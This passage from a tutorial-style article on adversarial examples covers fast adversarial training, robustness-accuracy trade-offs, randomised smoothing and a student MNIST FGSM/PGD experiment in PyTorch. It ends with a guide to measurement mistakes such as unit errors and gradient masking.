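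*SORA* (2026) groups the many other remedies by strategy, including extra noise, added penalties and step sizes that adapt during training. One of the noise methods, N-FGSM, uses a larger random start and doesn't clip the result. It kept 22.50% accuracy in the same test at 16/255. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that N-FGSM did collapse at 32/255 on CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. Even PGD training kept only 4.13% accuracy at that budget, so there was little accuracy to lose.

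Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed the collapse in more detail. Measured once per epoch, accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% between one epoch and the next. Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions fell from 0.82 to 0.00. Accuracy under three steps of PGD rose to 86%, so a test that weak would not have revealed the collapse.

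Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69% to 77% of the accuracy under PGD. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than 8 points below its best value so far. Pan adds this reset to a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

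Pan compared the result with those published in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which Pan co-wrote. The figures are accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |
| FGSM from the original image | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM from a random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% |
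| LIET, an earlier fast method | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |

Plain FGSM training scores above zero here because the benchmark keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Pan's method matches PGD training with averaged weights in 1.05 hours instead of 2. The evidence for the reset is weaker. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without it. None of the four runs with it collapsed, but three of them never triggered a reset. Pan notes that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The reset also doesn't fix plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts along with the weights.

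*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapsed network to a backdoored one, which an attacker has trained to respond to a hidden trigger. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes a trigger, much as in label leaking. This account is compatible with the previous one because it concerns what the network responds to, while the previous one concerns why training doesn't correct that response.

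### Does robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

In early experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST but reduced it by less than one point on ImageNet and by almost eight points on CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that it works like other methods against overfitting, which help when training data is scarce and can hurt when it is plentiful. The attacks used in training also differed. The MNIST and ImageNet results came from one-step training, which gives little protection against PGD.

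The theoretical dispute is about whether training on attacked images must reduce accuracy on unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues as showing that the loss is inherent, and a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues as arguing that a better definition of robustness can reconcile robustness with accuracy. The case for an inherent loss is strongest if Ilyas and colleagues are right about non-robust features, because a robust network then has to give up evidence that an ordinary one can use. However, people can still recognize what attacked photographs show, which suggests that a classifier could find enough evidence in other features.

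Bunzel measured how large the cost has been in practice. *VanillaBench* takes 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard, published between 2018 and 2024, and compares their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. For 184 of them, Bunzel found an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture:

| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Average clean accuracy | Average under AutoAttack | Average clean accuracy lost | Lost, exact matches only |
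|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

Only two robust models beat their matched network, by 0.4 points each. The matching is rough, since Bunzel took the ordinary networks' accuracies from published sources instead of retraining the networks, and only 90 of the matches are exact. Some choices in the comparison probably make the accuracy loss look smaller than it is. For example, about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models in the L∞ group used extra training data, and the ImageNet comparison uses an older training recipe for the ordinary networks.

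More training data can raise accuracy on both clean and attacked images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained a vision transformer, a type of network that compares patches of an image with one another. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% under PGD. When an image generator supplied 90% of the training images, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. At least part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training therefore comes from a shortage of data.

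### The best results so far

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench* has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255. AutoAttack overestimates the model's robustness, since a better attack listed by RobustBench lowers the second figure to 73.10%, which puts the model in second place. The model is an adversarially trained network with an extra step that suppresses small variations in the network's internal values, and the better attack takes this step into account. The first-place network was trained with 300 million synthetic images and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. On CIFAR-100, the RobustBench leader has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.67% under attack.

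Wu and colleagues report higher figures than either leader. Their largest vision transformer reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and 82.45% and 44.07% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 10,000 epochs. A better attack might lower these figures too. Even if they hold, the best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets a quarter of the images wrong under a perturbation of 8 grey levels.

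### Proving that no attack can succeed

These accuracies under attack are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy. For a very small network, a computer can check every perturbation within the budget by solving an exact optimisation problem. Wong and colleagues did this for an MNIST network trained with FGSM. At ε = 0.1, the network's accuracy under PGD was 97.53%, and the exact method verified an accuracy of 96.8%. At ε = 0.3, the calculation was too large to finish.

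Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for much larger networks. Talluri credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it in 2019. The method adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. If a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, and p is above one half, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below R can change the answer:

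R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the share of copies given each label can't change by more than a known amount.

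The guarantee is only that the label will stay the same, and that label may be wrong. To get a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, a tester counts the images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with an R at least as large as the budget. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the network on its own. Because the tester estimates p from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

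The guarantee also covers much less than the usual L∞ budget. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 per value can have an L2 norm of 1.74. With σ = 0.25 and 99.9% confidence, R reaches only about 0.95 even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label. More noise would extend the guarantee but lower the network's accuracy, because it would have to classify noisier images.

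## Measuring accuracy loss in a student experiment

In the usual experiment, students attack an ordinary digit classifier by perturbing every test image at several budgets, then plot its accuracy at each budget. They need the 10,000 MNIST test images, a small network and a few dozen lines of Python. Inkawhich's version, which loads a trained network and attacks the digits one at a time, ran in two and a half minutes on a graphics processor.

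### Training a practice model

This program loads the digits and trains a small convolutional network:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn
import torch.nn.functional as F
from torch.utils.data import DataLoader
from torchvision import datasets, transforms

torch.manual_seed(0)
as_pixels = transforms.ToTensor()
train_set = datasets.MNIST("data", train=True, download=True, transform=as_pixels)
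test_set = datasets.MNIST("data", train=False, download=True, transform=as_pixels)

net = nn.Sequential(
    nn.Conv2d(1, 16, 3), nn.ReLU(), nn.MaxPool2d(2),
    nn.Conv2d(16, 32, 3), nn.ReLU(), nn.MaxPool2d(2),
    nn.Flatten(), nn.Linear(800, 10))

def scores(x):
    return net((x - 0.1307) / 0.3081)

opt = torch.optim.Adam(net.parameters(), lr=0.001)
for epoch in range(2):
    for x, y in DataLoader(train_set, batch_size=128, shuffle=True):
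        opt.zero_grad()
        F.cross_entropy(scores(x), y).backward()
        opt.step()
```

`ToTensor` scales the pixel values to between 0 and 1. The network has two convolutional layers, each followed by a step that shrinks the image, and a final layer that gives ten scores. The function `scores` shifts and rescales the pixel values just before they enter the network, so the rest of the program can work on the 0 to 1 scale.

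The training settings come from *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026), a study from Minot State University. The study's network was a little larger and labelled 98.63% of the test digits correctly after two passes through the training data.

A student can also skip training and load someone else's weights. Inkawhich's network returns log probabilities instead of raw scores, but this doesn't affect the attack, because `F.cross_entropy` gives the same loss for both.

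### The measuring loop

The next part attacks all the test digits with FGSM at seven budgets. It also adds random noise of the same size to a second copy of each digit:

```python
net.eval()
for eps in [0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3]:
    kept_fgsm = kept_noise = 0
    for x, y in DataLoader(test_set, batch_size=500):
        x.requires_grad_()
        out = scores(x)
        loss = F.cross_entropy(out, y, reduction="sum")
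        grad = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0]
        with torch.no_grad():
            right = out.argmax(1) == y
            coin = torch.randint(0, 2, x.shape) * 2 - 1
            attacked = (x + eps * grad.sign()).clamp(0, 1)
            noisy = (x + eps * coin).clamp(0, 1)
            kept_fgsm += (right & (scores(attacked).argmax(1) == y)).sum().item()
            kept_noise += (right & (scores(noisy).argmax(1) == y)).sum().item()
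    print(eps, kept_fgsm / len(test_set), kept_noise / len(test_set))
```

Line by line, it works as follows:

- `net.eval()` switches the network to evaluation mode. Some networks contain parts that behave differently during training. Inkawhich's has dropout, which sets a random quarter of the values in one layer and half of those in another to zero. If a student leaves it on, clean accuracy drops and every gradient belongs to a different random version of the network.
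- `for eps in …` runs the whole test once for each budget.
- `kept_fgsm = kept_noise = 0` sets two counters to zero.
- `for x, y in …` takes the test digits and their true labels in 20 batches of 500.
- `x.requires_grad_()` makes PyTorch record how the loss depends on the pixels.
- `out = scores(x)` is the forward pass.
- `loss = …` adds up the 500 losses. Each digit's loss depends only on its own pixels, so the gradient of the total contains 500 separate input gradients.
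- `grad = …` is the backward pass to the pixels. It leaves the weights alone.
- `with torch.no_grad():` turns the recording off, because the remaining lines need no derivatives.
- `right = …` marks the digits that the network labels correctly before any change.
- `coin = …` picks +1 or −1 at random for every pixel.
- `attacked = …` takes the FGSM step and clips the result to the valid range.
- `noisy = …` changes every pixel by the same amount in the random direction, then clips.
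- The two `+=` lines classify the changed digits and count those that were right before and still are. The first condition matters because a step occasionally corrects a digit that the network had misread, and an attacker would not make that change.
- `print(…)` divides both counts by all 10,000 digits.

Many published programs take the gradient with respect to the normalised pixels instead. By the chain rule, this only multiplies every derivative by 0.3081, so the signs and the FGSM step stay the same. In an L2 attack on colour photographs, each colour usually has its own divisor, so the two gradients point in slightly different directions, and the attacker should first convert the gradient to the original pixel scale.

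### Adding PGD

PGD needs a function of its own:

```python
def pgd(x, y, eps, steps=40):
    size = 2.5 * eps / steps
    z = (x + eps * (2 * torch.rand_like(x) - 1)).clamp(0, 1)
    for _ in range(steps):
        z.requires_grad_()
        loss = F.cross_entropy(scores(z), y, reduction="sum")
        grad = torch.autograd.grad(loss, z)[0]
        z = z.detach() + size * grad.sign()
        z = z.clamp(x - eps, x + eps).clamp(0, 1)
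    return z
```

The third line picks the random start. The last line inside the loop brings every pixel back within ε of its original value and then into the valid range. With a step size of 2.5ε/40, the 40 steps add up to 2.5ε, so a pixel that starts at one edge of its allowed range can still reach the other. The student calls `pgd(x.detach(), y, eps)` before the `no_grad` line, because the function needs derivatives, and then counts the images still classified correctly, as for FGSM.

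### Two controls

At ε = 0, both columns must equal the clean accuracy exactly. If they don't, the program is changing the images in some other way. A common cause is clipping normalised pixels to the range 0 to 1. Normalised black is −0.42 and normalised white is 2.82, so this clipping damages every digit even without an attack.

Comparing the noise and FGSM columns shows how much of the accuracy loss comes from using the gradient to choose the perturbation, rather than from changing the image at all. Adding +ε or −ε to each pixel at random is a stricter control than drawing noise uniformly between −ε and +ε, which gives an L2 norm about 42% smaller. If accuracy falls as fast under noise as under FGSM, either ε is too large to show anything about adversarial examples or the program isn't using the gradient correctly.

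Random noise should do much less harm than an attack, because its effects on the score mostly cancel. In *Robustness of classifiers* (2016), random noise had to be about 400 times as large as the worst-case perturbation to fool a photograph classifier. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that random perturbations five times as large as a successful attack typically caused errors on fewer than 5% of images. In two examples where large random perturbations sometimes caused errors, they did so in only 4.15% of 2,000 tries for a picture of a cat and 0.2% for one of an aeroplane.

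One noisy copy per digit is enough here because the result is an average over 10,000 digits. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends at least 10,000 noisy copies of each image for some tests of defences, but those tests use noise as an attack and check whether any copy fools the classifier.

### Two recorded runs

Published results give a student something to check the program against. The table has the percentage of all 10,000 test digits that each network still labelled correctly:

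| ε | Inkawhich, FGSM | Hummel and colleagues, FGSM | Hummel and colleagues, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.73 | 98.63 | 98.63 |
| 0.02 | – | 97.67 | 97.58 |
| 0.05 | 96.30 | 95.03 | 93.90 |
| 0.10 | 90.59 | 84.62 | 75.14 |
| 0.15 | 77.93 | 60.20 | 32.47 |
| 0.20 | 55.79 | 27.89 | 6.02 |
| 0.25 | 32.54 | – | – |
| 0.30 | 16.54 | 1.72 | 0.41 |

Inkawhich's commentary doesn't match these figures. He describes a loss of about 4% at ε = 0.05 and says accuracy falls to the level of guessing between 0.25 and 0.3. The recorded loss at 0.05 is 2.4 points, and accuracy at 0.3 is still 16.54%. He probably wrote the text for an earlier run and didn't update it, which is an easy mistake to make in a student report too.

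Hummel and colleagues ran PGD with 20 steps of 0.01 from a random start. When they repeated the attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%, so the choice of start made almost no difference to overall accuracy. All five runs used the same trained network, so this range doesn't include the variation that retraining would produce.

Their step settings probably made PGD weaker than it could have been. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2. That is just enough to cross the whole allowed range at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.3 the range is 0.6 wide, so a pixel that starts near the wrong edge can't get halfway across. PGD still beat FGSM at every budget, but a better-tuned attack might have lowered accuracy further at ε = 0.15 and 0.2.

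Hummel and colleagues also tried a simple defence, rounding the attacked pixels to 16 grey levels before classification. At ε = 0.15, this raised accuracy under PGD from 32.47% to 46.56%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the attack. But they computed the perturbations without the rounding, so the result doesn't show how well the defence would work against an attacker who knew about it. They present it only as an illustration.

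### Reading the curves

Plotted against ε, all three columns have the same shape. Accuracy falls slowly, then steeply, then slowly again as few correct digits remain. For Inkawhich's network, each increase of 0.05 in the budget cost this much accuracy:

| Increase in ε | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 2.43 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 5.71 |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 12.66 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 22.14 |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | 23.25 |
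| 0.25 to 0.30 | 16.00 |

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal version of this curve as the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation is larger than ε. The drop between two budgets is the share of images whose distance to the nearest error lies between them. The curve is S-shaped because a few digits are close to an error, most are a moderate distance away and a few are far away. In Inkawhich's run, about half of the digits were still classified correctly at an ε of roughly 0.21.

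A measured FGSM curve approximates this ideal. FGSM can overshoot, so a digit misclassified at ε = 0.1 may be classified correctly at ε = 0.2, and the drops in the table are net of these recoveries. The ideal curve cannot rise as ε increases, so any rise in a measured curve results from a flaw in the attack.

In the Minot State run, the gap between FGSM and PGD is 0.1 points at ε = 0.02, 28 points at 0.15 and 1.3 points at 0.3. At tiny budgets the loss is nearly linear, so PGD's extra steps add little. At the largest budget, both attacks make the network misclassify almost every digit. A student who tests only one budget could conclude either that PGD is hardly worth running or that it is far superior.

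The area under the curve summarizes the results without relying on a single ε. For the ideal curve, it equals the average distance to the nearest error, counting images the network already gets wrong as zero. Connecting the recorded points with straight lines up to ε = 0.3 gives areas of about 0.205 for Inkawhich's network under FGSM, 0.166 for the Minot State network under FGSM, and 0.130 for the same network under PGD.

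### Similar clean accuracy, different losses

The two networks' accuracies differ by only 0.1 percentage points on clean digits, but by almost 18 points under FGSM at ε = 0.15. Clean accuracy depends only on which side of the decision boundary each image is on, while attacked accuracy also depends on how far the image is from the boundary.

Suppose two classifiers sort single pixels into dark and bright, one with a threshold of 0.5 and the other with a threshold of 0.25. If every dark pixel has the value 0.2 and every bright one 0.8, both classify every pixel correctly, so a clean test can't distinguish them. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can raise the dark pixels to 0.3. The classifier with the threshold of 0.25 then gets all the dark pixels wrong, while the other still makes no mistakes.

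*From adversarial examples to training robust models* records a run of a third network, which has four convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of 98.94%. Under PGD at ε = 0.1, with 20 steps of 0.01, it classified only 29.2% of the digits correctly, against 75.14% for the Minot State network with the same budget and steps. The attacks were not identical, since the tutorial's starts from the original image and doesn't clip to the valid range. More training on clean digits did not protect this network either. Over ten passes through the data, its clean error fell from 3.1% to 1.1%, while its error under PGD rose from 66.7% to 70.8% after dipping to 60.2%.

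It is unclear why the Minot State network lost more accuracy than Inkawhich's. The two have almost the same layout, with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 128 units, but Inkawhich's also has dropout and normalised pixels, and the two teams trained their networks separately. To find the cause, a student could change one of these differences at a time and train several networks from different random starts for each version.

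Which of two classifiers is more robust can also depend on the budget. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) shows that for any two separate sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers for which one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other at every budget in the second. Rankings of real classifiers also change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for published defences on CIFAR-10, 17 of them moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

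### Why accuracy can fall below guessing

The Minot State network classified 1.72% of digits correctly under FGSM at ε = 0.3 and 0.41% under PGD, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Accuracy falls below chance because the attacker uses the true label and deliberately pushes each image away from it. The network can still tell digits apart, and its wrong answers can be quite confident. In one example at ε = 0.15, Hummel and colleagues' network classified a 7 correctly with 99.9% confidence, then classified the attacked version as a 1 with 71% confidence.

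On the 0 to 1 scale, an attacker with a budget of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square. A classifier gives that square one label, so its worst-case accuracy can't be higher than the share of the most common digit, which in the MNIST test set is the 1, at 11.35%. An attacker who targets each image separately can lower accuracy further. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to plot accuracy against budget up to the point where the attack succeeds on every image. If accuracy levels off well above zero, the attack is probably failing for some reason other than the network's robustness.

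### From digits to photographs

The University of Idaho's *Adversarial Machine Learning Homework Assignment 1*, set in spring 2023, runs the same experiment on colour photographs. Its dataset is Imagenette, a selection of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes with 9,469 training images and 3,925 test images, in a version reduced to 160 pixels. The assignment has three tasks:

1. Train a classifier with a test accuracy above 90% (40 marks). The quickest way is to take a network that already recognises ImageNet photographs and add a new final layer, which takes 10 to 30 minutes on a graphics processor.
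2. Attack the first 200 test images with FGSM and PGD, using budgets of 1, 3, 5, 8, 20, 50 and 80 grey levels out of 255, and plot accuracy against ε (30 marks).
3. Make the classifier label 249 photographs of churches as gas pumps, at the same seven budgets (30 marks).

Students may use a ready-made library for the attacks, so they mostly measure and interpret the results. In the second task, they also show one photograph at five of the perturbation budgets, with the label the classifier gave it at each, and explain what an ε of 8/255 means. A full answer would name the norm and the pixel scale.

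The church task needs two percentages at each budget, because a targeted attack can fail in two ways. Suppose the classifier labels 20% of the attacked churches "church" and 30% "gas pump". The attack has caused an error on about 80% of the images, but the intended error on only 30%. The remaining 50% received some other label. Students compare FGSM with PGD on both measures, and PGD should produce the target label much more often. With FGSM, the share labeled "gas pump" may even rise and then fall at large budgets, as the single step overshoots.

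Four of the seven budgets are 8/255 (about 0.03) or less. On digits, these would cause almost no accuracy loss, since the Minot State network still got 97.67% right at 0.02 and 95.03% at 0.05 under FGSM. Photograph classifiers fail at much smaller perturbations. UvA DL Notebooks' *Tutorial 10*, from the University of Amsterdam, attacks a pretrained ResNet-34 on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. A single FGSM step of 0.02 on normalised pixels, about one grey level out of 255, raised its error from 19.10% to 93.56%. The true label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 60.52% of the photographs, compared with 4.30% before the attack.

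ImageNet's many similar classes make errors more likely, but they are not the main reason accuracy falls further than on MNIST. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, like MNIST, yet in *CIFAR10 and Adversaral Attacks*, a student lab from Ireland's South East Technological University, a small network classified only 4.77% of photographs correctly after an FGSM step of 0.03. The lab uses training images and doesn't clip the attacked ones, but this could hardly explain the 90-point gap with MNIST.

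Image content matters more. A digit image is nearly all black or white, and the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 differ from the background by almost the full brightness range, so a small change to each pixel does little to obscure which digit it is. Classes of photographs often differ in texture and shading, where neighbouring pixels vary by only a few grey levels. A colour photograph of 160 by 160 pixels also has 76,800 values, about a hundred times as many as a digit image, and many small changes can add up if the extra pixels contain real detail.

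The Idaho assignment's largest perturbations are plainly visible on photographs, but they are useful for checking that the curve goes down to zero.

To choose budgets for an unfamiliar dataset, a student can first run the attack on a few hundred images, starting at ε = 1/255 and doubling it each time. The student can then place most of the budgets in the range where accuracy falls fastest.

### What to put in the report

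Others can use a result only if they know what the attacker was allowed to do. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits, along with every setting of the attack. One sentence can report most of this: "On all 10,000 MNIST test digits, white-box FGSM with an L∞ budget of 0.15 on the 0 to 1 scale reduced accuracy from 98.63% to 60.20%." For PGD, the writer would add the step size, the number of steps, the type of starting point and the number of restarts.

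A good student report would also contain:

- the network's design, its training settings and the source of any downloaded weights
- a table of accuracies, beginning with ε = 0, for FGSM, PGD and random noise
- a plot with all three curves on the same axes, extended until the stronger attack leaves almost nothing
- several attacked images at their true size of perturbation, including some on which the attack failed, with the label before and after
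- the code, the random seed and the trained weights

The program should save the result of each attack on each image, as well as the totals. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack, and this can't be worked out from the totals. If FGSM and PGD each leave 60% of the images correctly labeled, the share labeled correctly under both could be anything from 20% to 60%.

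The discussion should explain the results instead of repeating the table. It might cover where the curve is steepest, how much of the loss remains after allowing for random noise, and whether PGD beat FGSM at every budget. If it didn't, the student should check the program for errors before attributing the result to the network. The conclusion should say that accuracy was 32.47% "under this attack".

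Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, and much of it is for researchers who claim to have built a defence. A student who attacks an ordinary network can therefore leave most of it out. If the student adds a defence, even one as simple as rounding pixel values, they also need to attack the complete system with the defence switched on.

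## Mistakes that make the measured loss wrong

An adversarial example proves that a classifier can get an image wrong, but a failed attack doesn't prove the reverse, because a better attack might have succeeded. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, while an attacker needs only one that does.

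The bound holds only if the program keeps every perturbation within the budget and counts the results correctly. Errors in units or counting can make the measured loss too large or too small.

### Units

Inkawhich's program shifts each pixel value and divides it by 0.3081 before the network receives it. A student who adds ε = 0.1 after that division changes the real pixel by only 0.1 × 0.3081 = 0.031, or about 8 grey levels instead of 25. Judging by the accuracies Inkawhich recorded at nearby values of ε, the student would measure about 97% accuracy instead of the correct 90.59%. The error grows with ε. At an intended ε of 0.3, the pixel changes by only 0.092, and the student would measure about 91% instead of 16.54%.

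The check is to convert both images to the 0 to 1 scale and print the largest difference between them:

```python
print((attacked - x).abs().max().item())
```

This should equal ε for FGSM, apart from rounding error, and should be at most ε for PGD.

L2 budgets need similar care because researchers normalise them differently. Athalye and colleagues give the size of one perturbation as 0.05 by one definition and 0.01 by another.

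### Counting

At ε = 0.2, Inkawhich's network classified 5,579 of 10,000 digits correctly, down from 9,873 before the attack. These two counts give several different percentages:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked accuracy | 5,579 / 10,000 | 55.8% |
| Accuracy lost | (9,873 − 5,579) / 10,000 | 42.9 points |
| Attack success rate | (9,873 − 5,579) / 9,873 | 43.5% |
| Error rate under attack | (10,000 − 5,579) / 10,000 | 44.2% |

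The last three figures are close only because the network was nearly perfect before the attack. If a classifier's accuracy falls from 60% to 30%, the drop is 30 percentage points, the attack success rate is 50% and the error rate is 70%. A report should name the measure and give both counts, so that readers can work out the other measures.

Inkawhich's program skips digits that the network misreads before the attack but keeps them in the denominator, which is correct for attacked accuracy. The program divides by the number of batches, which works only because each batch contains one digit. A student who copies that line into a program with batches of 500 will divide by 20 instead of 10,000.

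Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count any change in the classifier's label, even if its original label was wrong. Under that rule, an attack that accidentally corrects a mistake counts as a success.

### Too few images

The accuracy measured on a sample of images differs from the accuracy on all such images by chance. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

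1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5, where the margin is largest, it comes to:

| Images | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point |

The University of Idaho assignment uses 200 images, so if students measure 50%, the true value could easily be 44% or 56%. Professional tests often use about a thousand images. Torp and colleagues, for example, ran AutoAttack on 1,024.

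The assignment also specifies the first 200 test images. Many programs load photographs one class folder at a time, so the first 200 could all show the same kind of object. Choosing the 200 images at random avoids this.

Comparing two attacks takes fewer images if both use the same ones. Suppose FGSM fools a classifier on 90 of 200 images, and PGD fools it on those 90 and ten more. The 5-point difference is smaller than the margin of error on either accuracy. But the attacks have different results on ten images, and PGD succeeds on all ten. If the attacks were equally strong, that would happen only about once in a thousand times.

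### An attack that stops too soon

Hummel and colleagues ran 20 PGD steps of 0.01, too few to cover a budget of 0.3. From a random start, a pixel could reach the upper edge of its range only a third of the time. This hardly affected their result, because accuracy was already down to 0.41%. On a more robust network, the same settings could make the measured accuracy far too high.

To correct this, students can double the number of steps. If accuracy falls further, the original attack had not finished. In the `pgd` function from the previous section, doubling `steps` also halves the step size, so students should try a few step sizes separately. For photographs with a budget of 8/255, Carlini and colleagues say that white-box attacks usually need no more than 100 to 1,000 steps, although they cite a case that took a million. They also recommend at least ten random starts.

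Even a long attack can lose adversarial images it has already found if it returns the last image instead of the best one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) found this flaw in PGD in the four most widely used attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks and ART, which the Idaho assignment recommends). The `pgd` function in the previous section has the same flaw. To fix it, the student can classify the images after every step and save the first version of each that the network misclassifies.

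### Dropout left on

If a student forgets `net.eval()`, dropout stays on during the test. This lowers clean accuracy and weakens the attack, and both effects make the measured loss too small.

Stochastic activation pruning, a published defence, deliberately drops random values inside the network while it classifies an image. Its creators tested it with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients for each one, which reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Accuracy was still below 10% when they counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

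Batch normalisation, another common layer, rescales each image's values using the whole batch when the model is in training mode. An image's scores then depend on which other images the student attacks with it.

To check for both problems, the student can print `net.training`, which should be `False`, and run the clean test twice with the images in a different order each time. The two accuracies should be the same.

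### Rounding when saving images

An image file normally stores whole grey levels, so saving an attacked image rounds its pixel values. A budget of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, so a change that uses the full budget is saved as 25 or 26, and 26 is slightly over the budget. A change of less than half a grey level disappears. Rounding matters most for attacks designed to find the smallest possible perturbation.

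Some programs drop the fraction in a pixel value instead of rounding to the nearest level. If a pixel that should be 58 comes out of the calculation as 57.999996, these programs store 57. Saving the image as a JPEG loses even more information.

Students can avoid these mistakes by measuring accuracy before they save any images. If the experiment needs files, they should save the images as PNGs, load them again, and check both the labels and the largest pixel change.

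### Gradient masking

The most serious errors come from gradient masking, when a defence hides its adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for cases where the design of the defence makes this unavoidable. They describe three kinds:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding.
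- **Stochastic gradients** vary at random, because the defence randomly changes the image or the network each time.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** shrink to nothing or grow without limit, because the defence runs the image through a very long computation before classifying it.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers reported tests against white-box attackers, and none offered a proof of robustness. Seven defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying within the perturbation budgets in the original papers.

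Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the mercury in a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues kept the real encoding in the forward pass but used a smooth version in the backward pass. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from the reported 50% to 0%.

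Some of the other results are below. The budgets and datasets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy reported | Accuracy in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Trains the encoded network on attacked images | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | 32.8% | 0% |
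| PixelDefend | Uses an image generator to move the picture towards a more probable one | 46% | 9% |

The researchers who proposed the random resizing defence considered it computationally impossible for an attack to account for every possible size and position. Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradient over a random sample of them.

The encoding in the first row of the table made the network easier to attack, since a network adversarially trained without it had an accuracy of about 50% at the same budget. In the original paper, perturbations transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. A white-box attacker can also use transferred perturbations, so the paper's own results showed that the 80% figure was too high.

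The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for either, though the claim for one was only 16% accuracy at half the usual budget.

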